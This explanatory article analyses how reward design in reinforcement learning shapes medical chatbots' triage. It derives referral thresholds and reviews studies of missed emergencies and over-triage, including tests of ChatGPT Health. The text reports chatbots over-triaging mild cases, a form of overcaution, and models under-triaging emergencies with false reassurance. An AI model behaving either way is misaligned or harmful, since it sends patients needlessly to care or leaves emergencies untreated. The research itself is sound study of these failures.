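# Missed dangerous diagnoses and over-caution in reward design for medical AI

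## Two kinds of diagnostic error and how models are trained by reward

Reward design in medical AI is the choice of the scores that a language model receives for its answers during training. Developers increasingly train medical models by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a case, a scoring rule turns the answer into a number, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This method was developed on mathematics problems and computer code, where all wrong answers can be scored the same. In medicine, the scoring rule has to account for errors of very different severity, from those that can kill the patient to those that can waste an afternoon in a waiting room.

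### One patient, two errors

A 45-year-old tells a medical chatbot that their chest has felt tight for two hours. The most likely cause is a strained muscle or acid reflux, but suppose there is a 2% chance of a heart attack. The chatbot can advise going to an emergency department or resting at home, and either advice may turn out to be wrong.

Two per cent is a realistic figure for a patient who looks low-risk. Emergency doctors often grade chest pain with the HEART score, which adds up points for the history, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* cites a meta-analysis of more than 11,000 patients, in which 1.6% of those with a low-risk score had major cardiac events. The risk is higher in a broader group. Of the 1,000 patients with acute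 chest pain in *Computerized Self-Reported Medical History Taking to Support Early Rule Out*, 65 had an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or unstable angina.

A missed emergency, or false negative, occurs when the chatbot advises rest to a patient who is having a heart attack. *A systematic review of the applicability of emergency department assessment* reports that emergency departments misdiagnose and send home more than 2% of patients with an acute coronary syndrome, and that these patients are nearly twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who stay in hospital. Sending a patient with a strained muscle to hospital is a needless referral, or false positive. One such visit does little harm, but Americans made more than 7 million emergency visits for chest pain in 2020, according to *Evaluating the Efficacy of CPS, HEART and TIMI Score*. *How to Approach Patients with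 Acute Chest Pain* notes that excess admissions and tests use up money and beds that someone else may need.

A heart attack is a can't-miss diagnosis, a condition that a doctor must rule out even when it is unlikely, because missing it can kill or disable the patient. Other can't-miss causes of chest pain include pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery). These conditions can be very rare. *Patient Stratification for Improving Acute Chest Pain Management* followed 12,853 chest-pain visits that ended in discharge after a short observation, and found 25 major cardiac events, three pulmonary embolisms and one dissection over the next 30 days. However, those patients had already seen a doctor, while a chatbot usually has only the patient's description.

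Triage systems often have more than two grades of urgency, such as home care, a doctor's appointment this week and the emergency department now. Under-triage means assigning a lower grade than the case warrants, and over-triage means assigning a higher one. Telling a heart-attack patient to see a doctor within two days is under-triage, even though the patient is still told to seek care. It is also false reassurance, because it implies that waiting is safe.

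### The referral threshold

The decision to refer a patient depends on the probability of an emergency (p), the harm from missing an emergency (C_miss) and the harm from a needless referral (C_referral). Each harm is the extra harm compared with what would have been best for that patient, so right decisions count as zero.

Advising rest goes wrong only if there is an emergency, so its average cost is p × C_miss. Referring goes wrong only if there is none, so its average cost is (1 − p) × C_referral. Referring is therefore the cheaper choice when

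p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_referral.

Adding p × C_referral to both sides gives p × (C_miss + C_referral) > C_referral, and dividing by the sum of the two costs leaves

p > C_referral / (C_referral + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the referral threshold. It depends only on the cost ratio, C_miss divided by C_referral, so nobody has to choose between dollars and years of life as the unit. With a cost ratio of R, the threshold is 1 / (1 + R). At a ratio of 1 it is 1/2, and the patient should go to hospital only if an emergency is more likely than not. At a ratio of 10 it is 1/11, or about 9%, which is the value *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) calculates for safety-first triage with the same ratio. At a ratio of 100 it is 1/101, just under 1%.

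The patient with the 2% risk should therefore stay home at ratios of 1 and 10 and go to hospital at a ratio of 100. Among 1,000 such patients, 20 have a heart attack and 980 do not. Sending everyone home produces 20 missed emergencies and sending everyone in produces 980 needless referrals, so the two policies do equal harm when one miss is as bad as 49 needless referrals. For comparison, the American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021) set the cutoff for "low risk" at a 1% chance of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days, close to the threshold for a ratio of 100. The formula does not determine which ratio to use, and choosing one is harder than applying it.

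The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine. In 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, they described the "therapeutic threshold", the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good when no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of a test that carries its own risks, which creates two thresholds. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between them.

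*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is what a sick patient gains from treatment and H is what a healthy one loses by it. If the decision is about referral instead of treatment, B becomes C_miss and H becomes C_referral, which gives the formula above. Doctors seem to apply a similar rule intuitively. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable because it kills quickly. It contrasts this with chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain first.

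The arithmetic is sound, but its assumptions can fail. One is that the probability and the harms are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this is untrue when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurring blood clot, because the event is then counted twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. They also concede that clinicians have rarely used the model, whose thresholds tend to look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

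The formula also requires p to be well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If a model estimates a 2% risk for a group of patients and 6% of them turn out to have an emergency, then at any cost ratio between about 16 and 49 the threshold lies between 2% and 6%. The model will therefore keep the whole group at home when it should have sent them all in.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and the ROC curve

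Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that a triage system catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without an emergency whom it refers anyway. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that when a diagnostic test gives a reading on a continuous scale, choosing the cutoff means trading missed cases against false alarms. The same tradeoff applies to a model that assigns each case a probability.

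The table follows an invented but well-calibrated model through 1,000 chest-pain patients, of whom 20 have an emergency.

| Cost ratio | Referral threshold | Emergencies caught (of 20) | Needless referrals (of 980) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 (50%) | 6 | 5 |
| 10 | 1/11 (9%) | 15 | 78 |
| 100 | 1/101 (1%) | 19 | 294 |

All three rows use the same model and the same probabilities. Changing only the cutoff raises sensitivity from 30% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 30%. Each row has the lowest total penalty of the three at its own penalty ratio. If a needless referral counts as 1 and a missed emergency as 10, the middle row's total is 5 × 10 + 78 = 128, against 145 for the row above it and 304 for the row below. If a missed emergency counts as 100, the bottom row has the lowest total, at 394 against 578 for the middle row.

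Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible cutoff gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it measures how well the model ranks patients, and equals the chance that a randomly chosen emergency gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. A better model raises the whole curve, while changing the weight given to misses relative to false alarms only moves the system to another point on the same curve. A system that misses many emergencies may therefore be poor at telling them apart from other cases, or it may rank patients well but have too high a cutoff.

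The best point on the curve depends on how common emergencies are as well as on the cost ratio. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, state that the slope of the curve at this point equals the odds against an emergency divided by the cost ratio. In the example the odds against are 49 to 1. At a cost ratio of 10 the slope is 4.9, so lowering the cutoff is worthwhile as long as sensitivity rises by at least 4.9 percentage points for each extra percentage point of false alarms. At a ratio of 100, a gain of half a point is enough.

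### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A chatbot usually writes an answer without computing a probability and comparing it with a threshold. Its training shapes which answer it is likely to write. Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in a given case. For the patient with chest tightness, a policy might advise going to the emergency department 70% of the time and resting at home 30% of the time.

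Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes those odds by scoring the model's own answers. The model samples one or more answers to a case, and a checker, usually a short program that compares each answer with a reference, scores them. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats over thousands of cases. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method this name, a correct answer earns 10 points and any other answer earns 0. Older methods scored answers with a second neural network trained on human preferences.

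*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) made this approach famous. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, coding and logic, giving it points for a correct final answer and a tidy format but none for its reasoning. Its score on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model saw no worked solutions during this training, so the improvement came from the points alone.

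Within weeks, *Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to medicine, training a small model on 10,178 multiple-choice questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. A checker gave 1 for the right letter, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. On health questions from a different test, the model beat a conventionally trained one by about 8 percentage points. In one training question, the right answer for a pregnant woman with a urinary infection is the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. A model that picked doxycycline, which doctors generally avoid in pregnancy, would get the same 0 as one that picked ampicillin.

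Zhang and colleagues also tried rewards that deducted points for wrong answers. Accuracy fell slightly, and the model more often took the shortcut of giving its answer before reasoning. This suggests that penalties can have drawbacks, but it is weak evidence about penalties for dangerous errors, because the training data didn't mark which wrong answers were dangerous.

Many later medical models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical AI agents, lists several that read medical images. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same case, 16 in DeepSeek-AI's runs, and measures how far each answer's score is from the group's average, relative to the spread of the scores. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. Limits on the size of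 each step and a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model keep the changes gradual. Proximal policy optimization, which Zhang and colleagues used, needs an extra network to predict an answer's score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

Checkers have also become more elaborate. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model that reads pathology cases, proposes a ranked list of diagnoses and asks for further examinations. The diagnosis score is higher when the true disease is near the top of the list and when the list is short. At the final stage, a single correct diagnosis scores 1, and the same diagnosis followed by one alternative scores about 0.66. A list that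 omits the true disease scores 0 for diagnosis, whether that disease is harmless or deadly.

Suppose the patient with chest pain is having a heart attack and the reference answer is "emergency department now". Of 16 sampled answers, 12 match it, three advise an appointment this week and one advises rest. A checker that returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else gives an average score of 0.75, and GRPO penalizes the four wrong answers equally. Now suppose the pain comes from a strained muscle and the reference answer is "rest at home". An answer that sends this patient to hospital also gets 0. Apart from any caution the model had before training, only the score could teach it to treat the two errors differently. What should the checker return when the model sends a patient with a heart attack home, and when it sends a patient with a strained muscle to hospital?

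## Why rewarding only the correct diagnosis can teach false reassurance

Many developers choose the simplest scoring rule, which gives full marks for matching the reference diagnosis and the same lower score to every other answer. This correctness-only reward does no harm when the patient's history is enough to determine the diagnosis, because the correct answer is then also the safe one. It can teach false reassurance when a harmless disease and a dangerous one produce the same history.

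### The most probable diagnosis earns the most

Suppose the checker gives 1 for the right diagnosis and 0 for any other. The average score for naming a disease is then the probability p that the patient has it, so naming the most probable disease gives the highest average score. The same is true if right answers score c and all wrong answers score w, as long as c is larger than w, because the average is then w + (c − w) × p, which rises with p. In both cases, the average doesn't depend on how dangerous the unnamed diseases are.

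In an invented example, 1,000 patients describe the same headache to a chatbot. 700 have migraine, 270 have another harmless cause and 30 have a bleed in the brain, and the chatbot cannot tell from their histories who has which. In the example, patients who are given a harmless diagnosis stay home, and those who are told "brain bleed" go to hospital. The last two columns give the total harm, counting each needless referral as 1.

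| Answer given to all 1,000 | Average score | Missed bleeds | Needless referrals | Cost at ratio 10 | Cost at ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine | 0.70 | 30 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Other harmless cause | 0.27 | 30 | 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Brain bleed | 0.03 | 0 | 970 | 970 | 970 |

Always answering "migraine" is right 70% of the time but misses all 30 bleeds. Referring everyone is better if a missed bleed is more than 970/30, or about 32, times as bad as an unnecessary referral, but the reward ranks the three answers the same way however bad a missed bleed is. The reward also doesn't favour varying the diagnosis. A model that named each disease as often as it occurs would earn an average reward of 0.7² + 0.27² + 0.03², or about 0.56. Always answering "migraine" raises the average to 0.70, so training tends to remove even the 3% of answers that mention a bleed.

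Scoring the advice instead of the diagnosis doesn't help these patients, since "rest at home" would be right for 97% of them. It does help when the probability of an emergency is split among several diseases. If a patient has a 40% chance of migraine, 30% of a brain bleed and 30% of meningitis, the chance of an emergency is 60%, yet "migraine" is still the best-scoring diagnosis.

The argument applies only to the part of an answer that the checker scores. A chatbot might answer "probably migraine, but go to hospital if the pain came on within seconds", and a checker that scores only the diagnosis would give the same score with or without the warning. The argument also assumes that training doesn't change what the model notices in a case. Training a model to notice a telling clue can make it both more accurate and better at catching bleeds.

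A model can agree with the labels in most cases and still miss nearly all the emergencies. *Guideline-as-Oracle* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model as a telephone nurse on 201 eye complaints adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers settled the labels themselves, and 42 of the complaints were labelled emergencies. Before any triage training, the model agreed with the labels in 61.7% of cases but caught only four emergencies. Answering "routine" to every caller would have scored 55.7% and caught none.

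The team also trained a model on dialogues with shuffled urgency labels, so the text no longer carried information about the label. That model labeled all 201 callers "routine". Wang and colleagues used supervised training on example dialogues rather than reinforcement learning, but under either method the most common label is the best guess when nothing distinguishes the patients.

### How medical training recipes score answers

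HuatuoGPT-o1 was an early medical model of this kind. To build it, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024, *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*) collected 192,000 multiple-choice exam questions, kept 40,000 harder ones, and rewrote them without the answer options. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer matched the reference. A right answer received a reward of 1, a wrong one 0.1, and an answer without prior reasoning 0. Reinforcement learning raised the smaller version's average on a set of medical benchmarks from 59.8% to 63.9%. In the headache example, this reward would give "migraine" 0.73 on average and "brain bleed" about 0.13.

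The choice of questions matters as well as the score. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o remove questions whose correct answer might be ambiguous. This makes the checking more reliable but discards cases like the invented headache, where one history fits several diseases. The remaining questions can teach a model to recognize a bleed from its clues, but give it little practice deciding what to do when the clues are missing.

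Training recipes from 2026 still mainly reward correct answers. *CURE-Med* (2026), which trains models to answer medical questions in several languages, uses exact matching for closed questions. For open questions, a language model gives a score from 0 to 1 for agreement with the reference answer. Further points depend on language and format. *InfiMed2* (2026) trains on about 19,000 questions, most of them about medical images and 1,800 from a collection in the style of American licensing exams. Its reward weights format and accuracy at 1 to 9, so on a scale from 0 to 1, a wrong answer in the right format would earn 0.1, as in HuatuoGPT-o1.

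Some newer rewards assess more than the final answer. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* describes rewards for radiology report writing that check each finding against the reference. *CARE* (2026) criticizes outcome-only training because a model can learn to guess the right label without valid clinical reasoning, and it tries to reward sounder reasoning. This addresses a different problem from missed dangerous diagnoses, because a model can reason soundly from the headache history to "migraine" and still miss all 30 bleeds.

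### Exam cases as a hidden safety weight

The main objection to the false-reassurance argument is that models don't train on ordinary patients. Exam authors and benchmark designers favor dangerous diseases, so emergencies are far more common in their cases than in a clinic. In *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026), for example, the patient needs immediate referral in 100 of 200 test vignettes about fever in Nigeria. The designers deliberately included a higher proportion of urgent cases than the clinics see, to test safety. A model trained on such a mix would expect emergencies too often and refer patients more readily.

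Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect. Once a patient's history is known, the odds of an emergency equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that history is among patients with emergencies as among other patients.

Suppose half the training cases are emergencies, but only 5% of real ones are. The starting odds of an emergency are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 19 in the clinic. A model rewarded equally for correctly answering "emergency" and "not an emergency" learns to answer "emergency" when the odds in its training data exceed 1. Since the starting odds there are even, this happens when the patient's findings are more likely in an emergency than otherwise (a likelihood ratio above 1). If the model keeps this rule in the clinic, it refers every patient whose true odds exceed 1 to 19, a probability of 5%. That is the right threshold if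 missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, since 1 / (1 + 19) = 5%.

Suppose a patient's history is three times as common among emergencies as among other cases. Such a patient has a 75% chance of being an emergency in the training data, but only a 3/22 chance, or about 14%, in the clinic. Referring this patient would be wrong if both errors were equally bad, but right if missing an emergency were 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. In general, the relative weight that training implicitly gives to a missed emergency is the odds of an emergency in training divided by the odds in real use.

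This weight can still be too small. If the headache patients come to the same clinic, their 3% risk is below the 5% threshold, so the model sends them home. It would send them in only if more than 63% of the training cases were emergencies. The weight also varies by disease. A condition gets no extra weight if it makes up the same share of cases in training as in the clinic. If the training set doesn't include the condition, it gets no protection.

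Experiments support the view that case mix matters, though few isolate its effect. Wang and colleagues added 309 training samples, including 136 emergencies. On a separate set of 191 cases, the share of emergencies caught rose from 59% to 83%. Accuracy rose by only 1.4 percentage points, and over-triage increased. The new samples also varied the callers' phrasing, so the extra emergencies may not explain the whole gain.

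In medical imaging, *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) found that a baseline model performed better on findings more common in its training data, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was −0.16 for a model trained on a smaller selection with fewer normal scans and more of some rare findings. *LLM-Bootstrapped Targeted Finding Guidance for Factual MLLM-based Medical Report Generation* (2026) makes a similar correction on purpose. Rare but critical findings appear in fewer than 1% of its cases, so it shifts the model's internal score for each finding by the log-odds of the finding's training frequency. In the clinic example, the equivalent shift would be log 19.

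The mix of cases in the training data can also distort answers. Hua and colleagues rewarded their pathology model for listing the true disease and found that models learned to add rare diseases to every patient's list. They traced this to unusual cases in the training data and added a penalty for implausible diagnoses.

The calculation also assumes that a model keeps using the base rate from its training cases, and a language model may not. Its pretraining text covers how common diseases are before it is trained on any exam questions, and it may learn that exam patients are sicker than people who write to a chatbot. It could then favor a dangerous diagnosis in an exam vignette and migraine in a chat, so the hidden weight would disappear in chats, where patients need it.

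### Models before and after training

The claim that rewarding only the correct diagnosis can teach false reassurance rests mostly on mathematical derivation. The mathematics shows which answer earns the most reward, but not how far training moves a real model toward that answer or how many patients would get worse advice. A direct test would train a model on realistic cases with a correctness-only reward and count the emergencies it misses before and after training. Published comparisons approximate this test in different ways, and their results are mixed.

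Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, trained a small model to label chest X-rays, first on worked examples and then with GRPO, which rewarded it for matching the reference labels. They report F1 scores, which fall when a model misses findings or reports false ones. On 518 X-rays from Stanford, GRPO raised the score for lung opacity, a common and nonspecific finding, from 0.16 to 0.74. The score for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, fell from 0.21 to zero, so the model no longer correctly identified any cases. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can kill, the score rose from 0.18 to 0.29 on this test but fell from 0.42 to 0.32 on X-rays from another source.

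This looks like a shift toward common answers, but GRPO may instead have undone what the worked examples had taught. Before any of this training, the model already scored 0.75 on lung opacity and zero on consolidation.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly gains from adding GRPO, with a reward for accuracy and format, after supervised training. Three small models were trained to extract diseases from written radiology reports. In a test set of 100 reports, three described a pneumothorax. After GRPO, the number detected rose from two to three for one model and from one to three for another, and stayed at one for the third. Three cases are too few to establish much. The task is also easier because the report states the finding, which leaves little uncertainty in which a bias toward common diseases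 could affect the answer.

Wang and colleagues also applied GRPO to their telephone nurse. The resulting model caught 18 of 42 emergencies, while a version with only supervised training caught 29. However, 80 of the GRPO model's 201 conversations ended without any advice. The reward also included scores for format and process, and the researchers had lost the exact model that GRPO started from, so the drop is weak evidence about correctness rewards in particular. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) reports that average reward rose in simulated consultations while results on high-risk cases worsened, although its main diagnostic test had only two such cases.

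Developers face a related risk when they use accuracy to choose which version of a model to keep. In one of Wang and colleagues' supervised runs, the model called none of 23 emergencies "routine" after the first pass through the data, three of 24 after the second, and one of 27 after the third. Accuracy peaked after the second pass, so a developer selecting on accuracy would have kept the version that most often made this dangerous error, though the counts are tiny and come from slightly different sets of cases.

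### Scoring can't-miss diagnoses

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model considered the dangerous possibilities. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) measured this with NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients for teaching clinical reasoning. An earlier study had identified "cannot-miss" diagnoses for 18 of the 20 cases, and three physicians verified them. The researchers gave the model only the information available at triage and counted how many of these diagnoses appeared in its list of possible diagnoses. They excluded the other two cases, for which the earlier study had identified none.

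OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, included a median of 92% of the cannot-miss diagnoses, which was not significantly better than the older GPT-4 or the physicians. But it earned a perfect score for its written reasoning in 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 for GPT-4, and it found the exact or a very close diagnosis in 88.6% of 70 difficult published cases, compared with 72.9% for GPT-4.

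One would expect this pattern if training improved the main diagnosis but left attention to danger unchanged. But 18 cases may be too few to detect a moderate improvement, and OpenAI has not published the rewards it used. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reports a similar gap in another study. Every model tested reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information, but all did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier in the process.

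Asking for a list of diagnoses doesn't by itself reward safety. Hua and colleagues' rule favours short lists. Under it, a correct diagnosis scores 1 on its own, about 0.66 in first place of two, and about 0.34 in second. For the headache patients, "migraine" alone averages 0.70, while "migraine, then brain bleed" averages 0.7 × 0.66 + 0.03 × 0.34, or about 0.47. The second list includes the can't-miss diagnosis for every patient but scores about a third less. Because the scores for the places on a list always add up to 1, no list can earn a higher average diagnosis score than the most probable disease alone.

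*The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* used a stricter grading rule, under which physicians marked an otherwise correct diagnosis as wrong if it left out a critical condition. For example, "gastroenteritis" was wrong for a patient who had developed hemolytic uremic syndrome, a complication that can be fatal. As a training reward, this rule would stop a model from earning full marks for naming the less serious condition and omitting the dangerous one. It would not help with the headache patients, most of whom have only migraine.

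Counting can't-miss diagnoses has the opposite weakness, since a model can get a perfect score by listing every dangerous disease for every patient. The measure also ignores what the model tells the patient to do, which can hide many errors. An earlier version of Gabriel and Olawuyi's safety score accepted either "refer now" or "refer today" for an emergency, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 100%. A stricter count showed that in 77 of the 100 emergencies, it had told the patient to go today instead of immediately.

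Medical AI has given false reassurance in real care. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined advice to clinicians in African primary care and found major reasoning gaps or misleading information in 24 of 1,469 outputs. One wrongly reassured the clinician about an abnormal blood count, and another omitted a pregnancy test for a young woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. No evidence links these errors to a particular reward.

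Current chatbots generally err toward caution rather than reassurance. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 786 wrong urgency levels, of which 763 were too high. *AcuityBench* (2026) also found that models mostly over-triage mild cases, although they still under-triage some true emergencies. But commercial chatbots also receive other training, including training to be cautious about health, so we cannot tell from their behaviour what a correctness-only reward would have taught them.

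## The trade-off models make when none is stated

A chatbot that sends some patients to hospital and tells others to wait acts as if a missed emergency were some number of times worse than an unnecessary hospital visit, even if nobody chose that number. Researchers can estimate this ratio from the chatbot's answers and test whether stating a different one in the prompt changes them. Much of this work uses test cases that doctors wrote to examine ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. Most chatbots in published tests lean toward caution, but ChatGPT Health missed about half of the emergencies.

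### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, and Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it two days later. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the vignette included a remark such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious. They entered each of the resulting 960 prompts in a new conversation.

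Every prompt gave the tool four levels to choose from: monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency room now. Three physicians had independently set the correct level for each vignette using clinical guidelines and their own expertise, and they agreed closely. They settled on a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighboring levels for the other half.

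Four of the vignettes with a single correct level were emergencies, and their variants produced 64 answers. In 33 of these (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency room. It also told 83 of 128 patients who could have stayed at home to seek care, though it sent none of them to the emergency room. Accuracy was much higher in the middle of the scale, at 93% for patients who needed a doctor within weeks and 77% for those who needed one within two days.

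A single cost ratio cannot describe this pattern, because a four-level scale has three boundaries and a tool can be cautious at one and lax at another. ChatGPT Health tended to send people with minor complaints to a doctor but tended not to send sick people to the emergency room. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the tool favors the middle categories, perhaps because its training data contained few extreme cases.

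The 64 emergency answers cover only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In the version with measurements, the patient is still wheezing after four doses from a rescue inhaler and has slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, which can be an early sign of respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health mentioned this sign in an explanation, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The team later tested the tool on four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection. It got all 128 answers right, so its misses may be limited to emergencies that are still developing.

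In the *Peer Review File* published by the journal, *Nature Medicine*, one reviewer objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions. The reviewer added that the variants barely changed the answers, so the team had not really tested the tool 960 times. The headline figure rests on 64 answers to four vignettes, which carry much less information than 64 answers to different patients. The reviewer also thought that the prompts did not resemble what a patient would write, and that requiring a one-letter answer prevented the tool from hedging. Another reviewer pointed out that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to consult a chatbot.

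The researchers responded by adding the textbook emergencies and describing the study as a stress test. They acknowledged that the forced choice was a limitation, and they had not tried other wordings of the prompt. They argued that real users would give less complete information than the vignettes contained, so the tool was unlikely to do better in practice.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." According to Digital Health Insights, the company said the tool is meant for conversations in which users add details when asked follow-up questions. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported that OpenAI welcomed independent research and was continuously updating the model. None of these replies included data on how often the tool misses emergencies in real conversations.

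### How the answer format changes the count

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection about format in a replication that gave the 60 vignettes to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. They used the original prompts and also rewrote each vignette as a patient might phrase it. The models answered the rewritten version once in free text and once with a single letter. Two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels.

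The table shows how many answers sent the patient to the emergency room for each of the four emergency vignettes. It gives both counts where the two judges disagreed about the free text. The replication used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompts | Six models, original prompts | Six models, patient wording, free text | Six models, patient wording, one letter |
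|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 11 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 3 of 16 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 1 of 16 | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Share of emergencies under-triaged | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The six models missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health did when given the original prompts, but when they answered in free text, their miss rate rose to almost exactly the ChatGPT Health rate that had caused alarm. Every free-text miss was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, though much of the advice was more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones at once, being seen the same day, and going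 to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient could not measure them. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so they counted this as a miss.

Free text doesn't always make a model look worse. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case the same team had prepared, three models recommended emergency care in 0–24% of answers when they had to choose a letter, but in all answers when they could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also warn that the models generated new answers for each format. So a difference between formats may come from the advice itself or from how the judges scored it.

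The correct level for the asthma case is in dispute. The physician who audited the replication did not think the emergency room was the only defensible choice, but Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay in such a case. If "within 24–48 hours" were also acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health would have missed only the five ketoacidosis cases out of 32, or 16%. That would still be a serious failure rate, but all the misses would come from a single illness.

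### Inferring a cost ratio from a model's answers

In July 2026, Yamin and colleagues reanalyzed the ChatGPT Health vignettes to test whether models miss emergencies because they rank patients poorly or because their referral threshold is too high. They asked each model about each case in two separate conversations. In one, they asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs or actions. In the other, they asked whether the patient should go to the emergency room now, yes or no.

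The researchers then looked for the cost ratio that best explained a model's decisions, given its own probabilities. Suppose a model refers everyone it thinks has at least a 20% chance of an emergency and nobody it puts at 15% or less. Its threshold is then between 15% and 20%. Since a threshold of *t* corresponds to a ratio of (1 − *t*) / *t*, the model acts as if a missed emergency were between 4 and 5.7 times as bad as a needless referral.

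Real models are less consistent and may refer one patient at a stated probability of 15% while keeping another at 20% at home. Yamin and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic curve to describe how the chance of referral rises with the stated probability. The threshold is the probability at which referral is 50% likely. As a check, they counted how often a model's decisions matched the rule "refer above this threshold", and agreement was generally 80% to 100%.

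The main comparison excludes the 384 prompts for which the physicians had accepted either the emergency room or a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. The remaining 576 cases comprised 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. The published answers of ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The other models caught 94–100%, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%.

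A model at the worse end of both ranges would miss about four emergencies instead of 33, but would make about 93 more needless referrals than ChatGPT Health. That is better if one missed emergency is worse than about three needless referrals. Many of these referrals are also less wasteful than "needless" suggests. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* implies that ChatGPT Health made about 50 needless referrals. At least 35 were for patients who needed a doctor within two days anyway.

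The models differed much less in how well they ranked the patients. All of them, including GPT-5-mini, the small model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used, had an area under the ROC curve between 0.95 and 0.99, out of a possible 1. Yamin and colleagues infer that the differences in missed emergencies come mostly from the models' implicit preferences, not from an inability to recognize who is sick.

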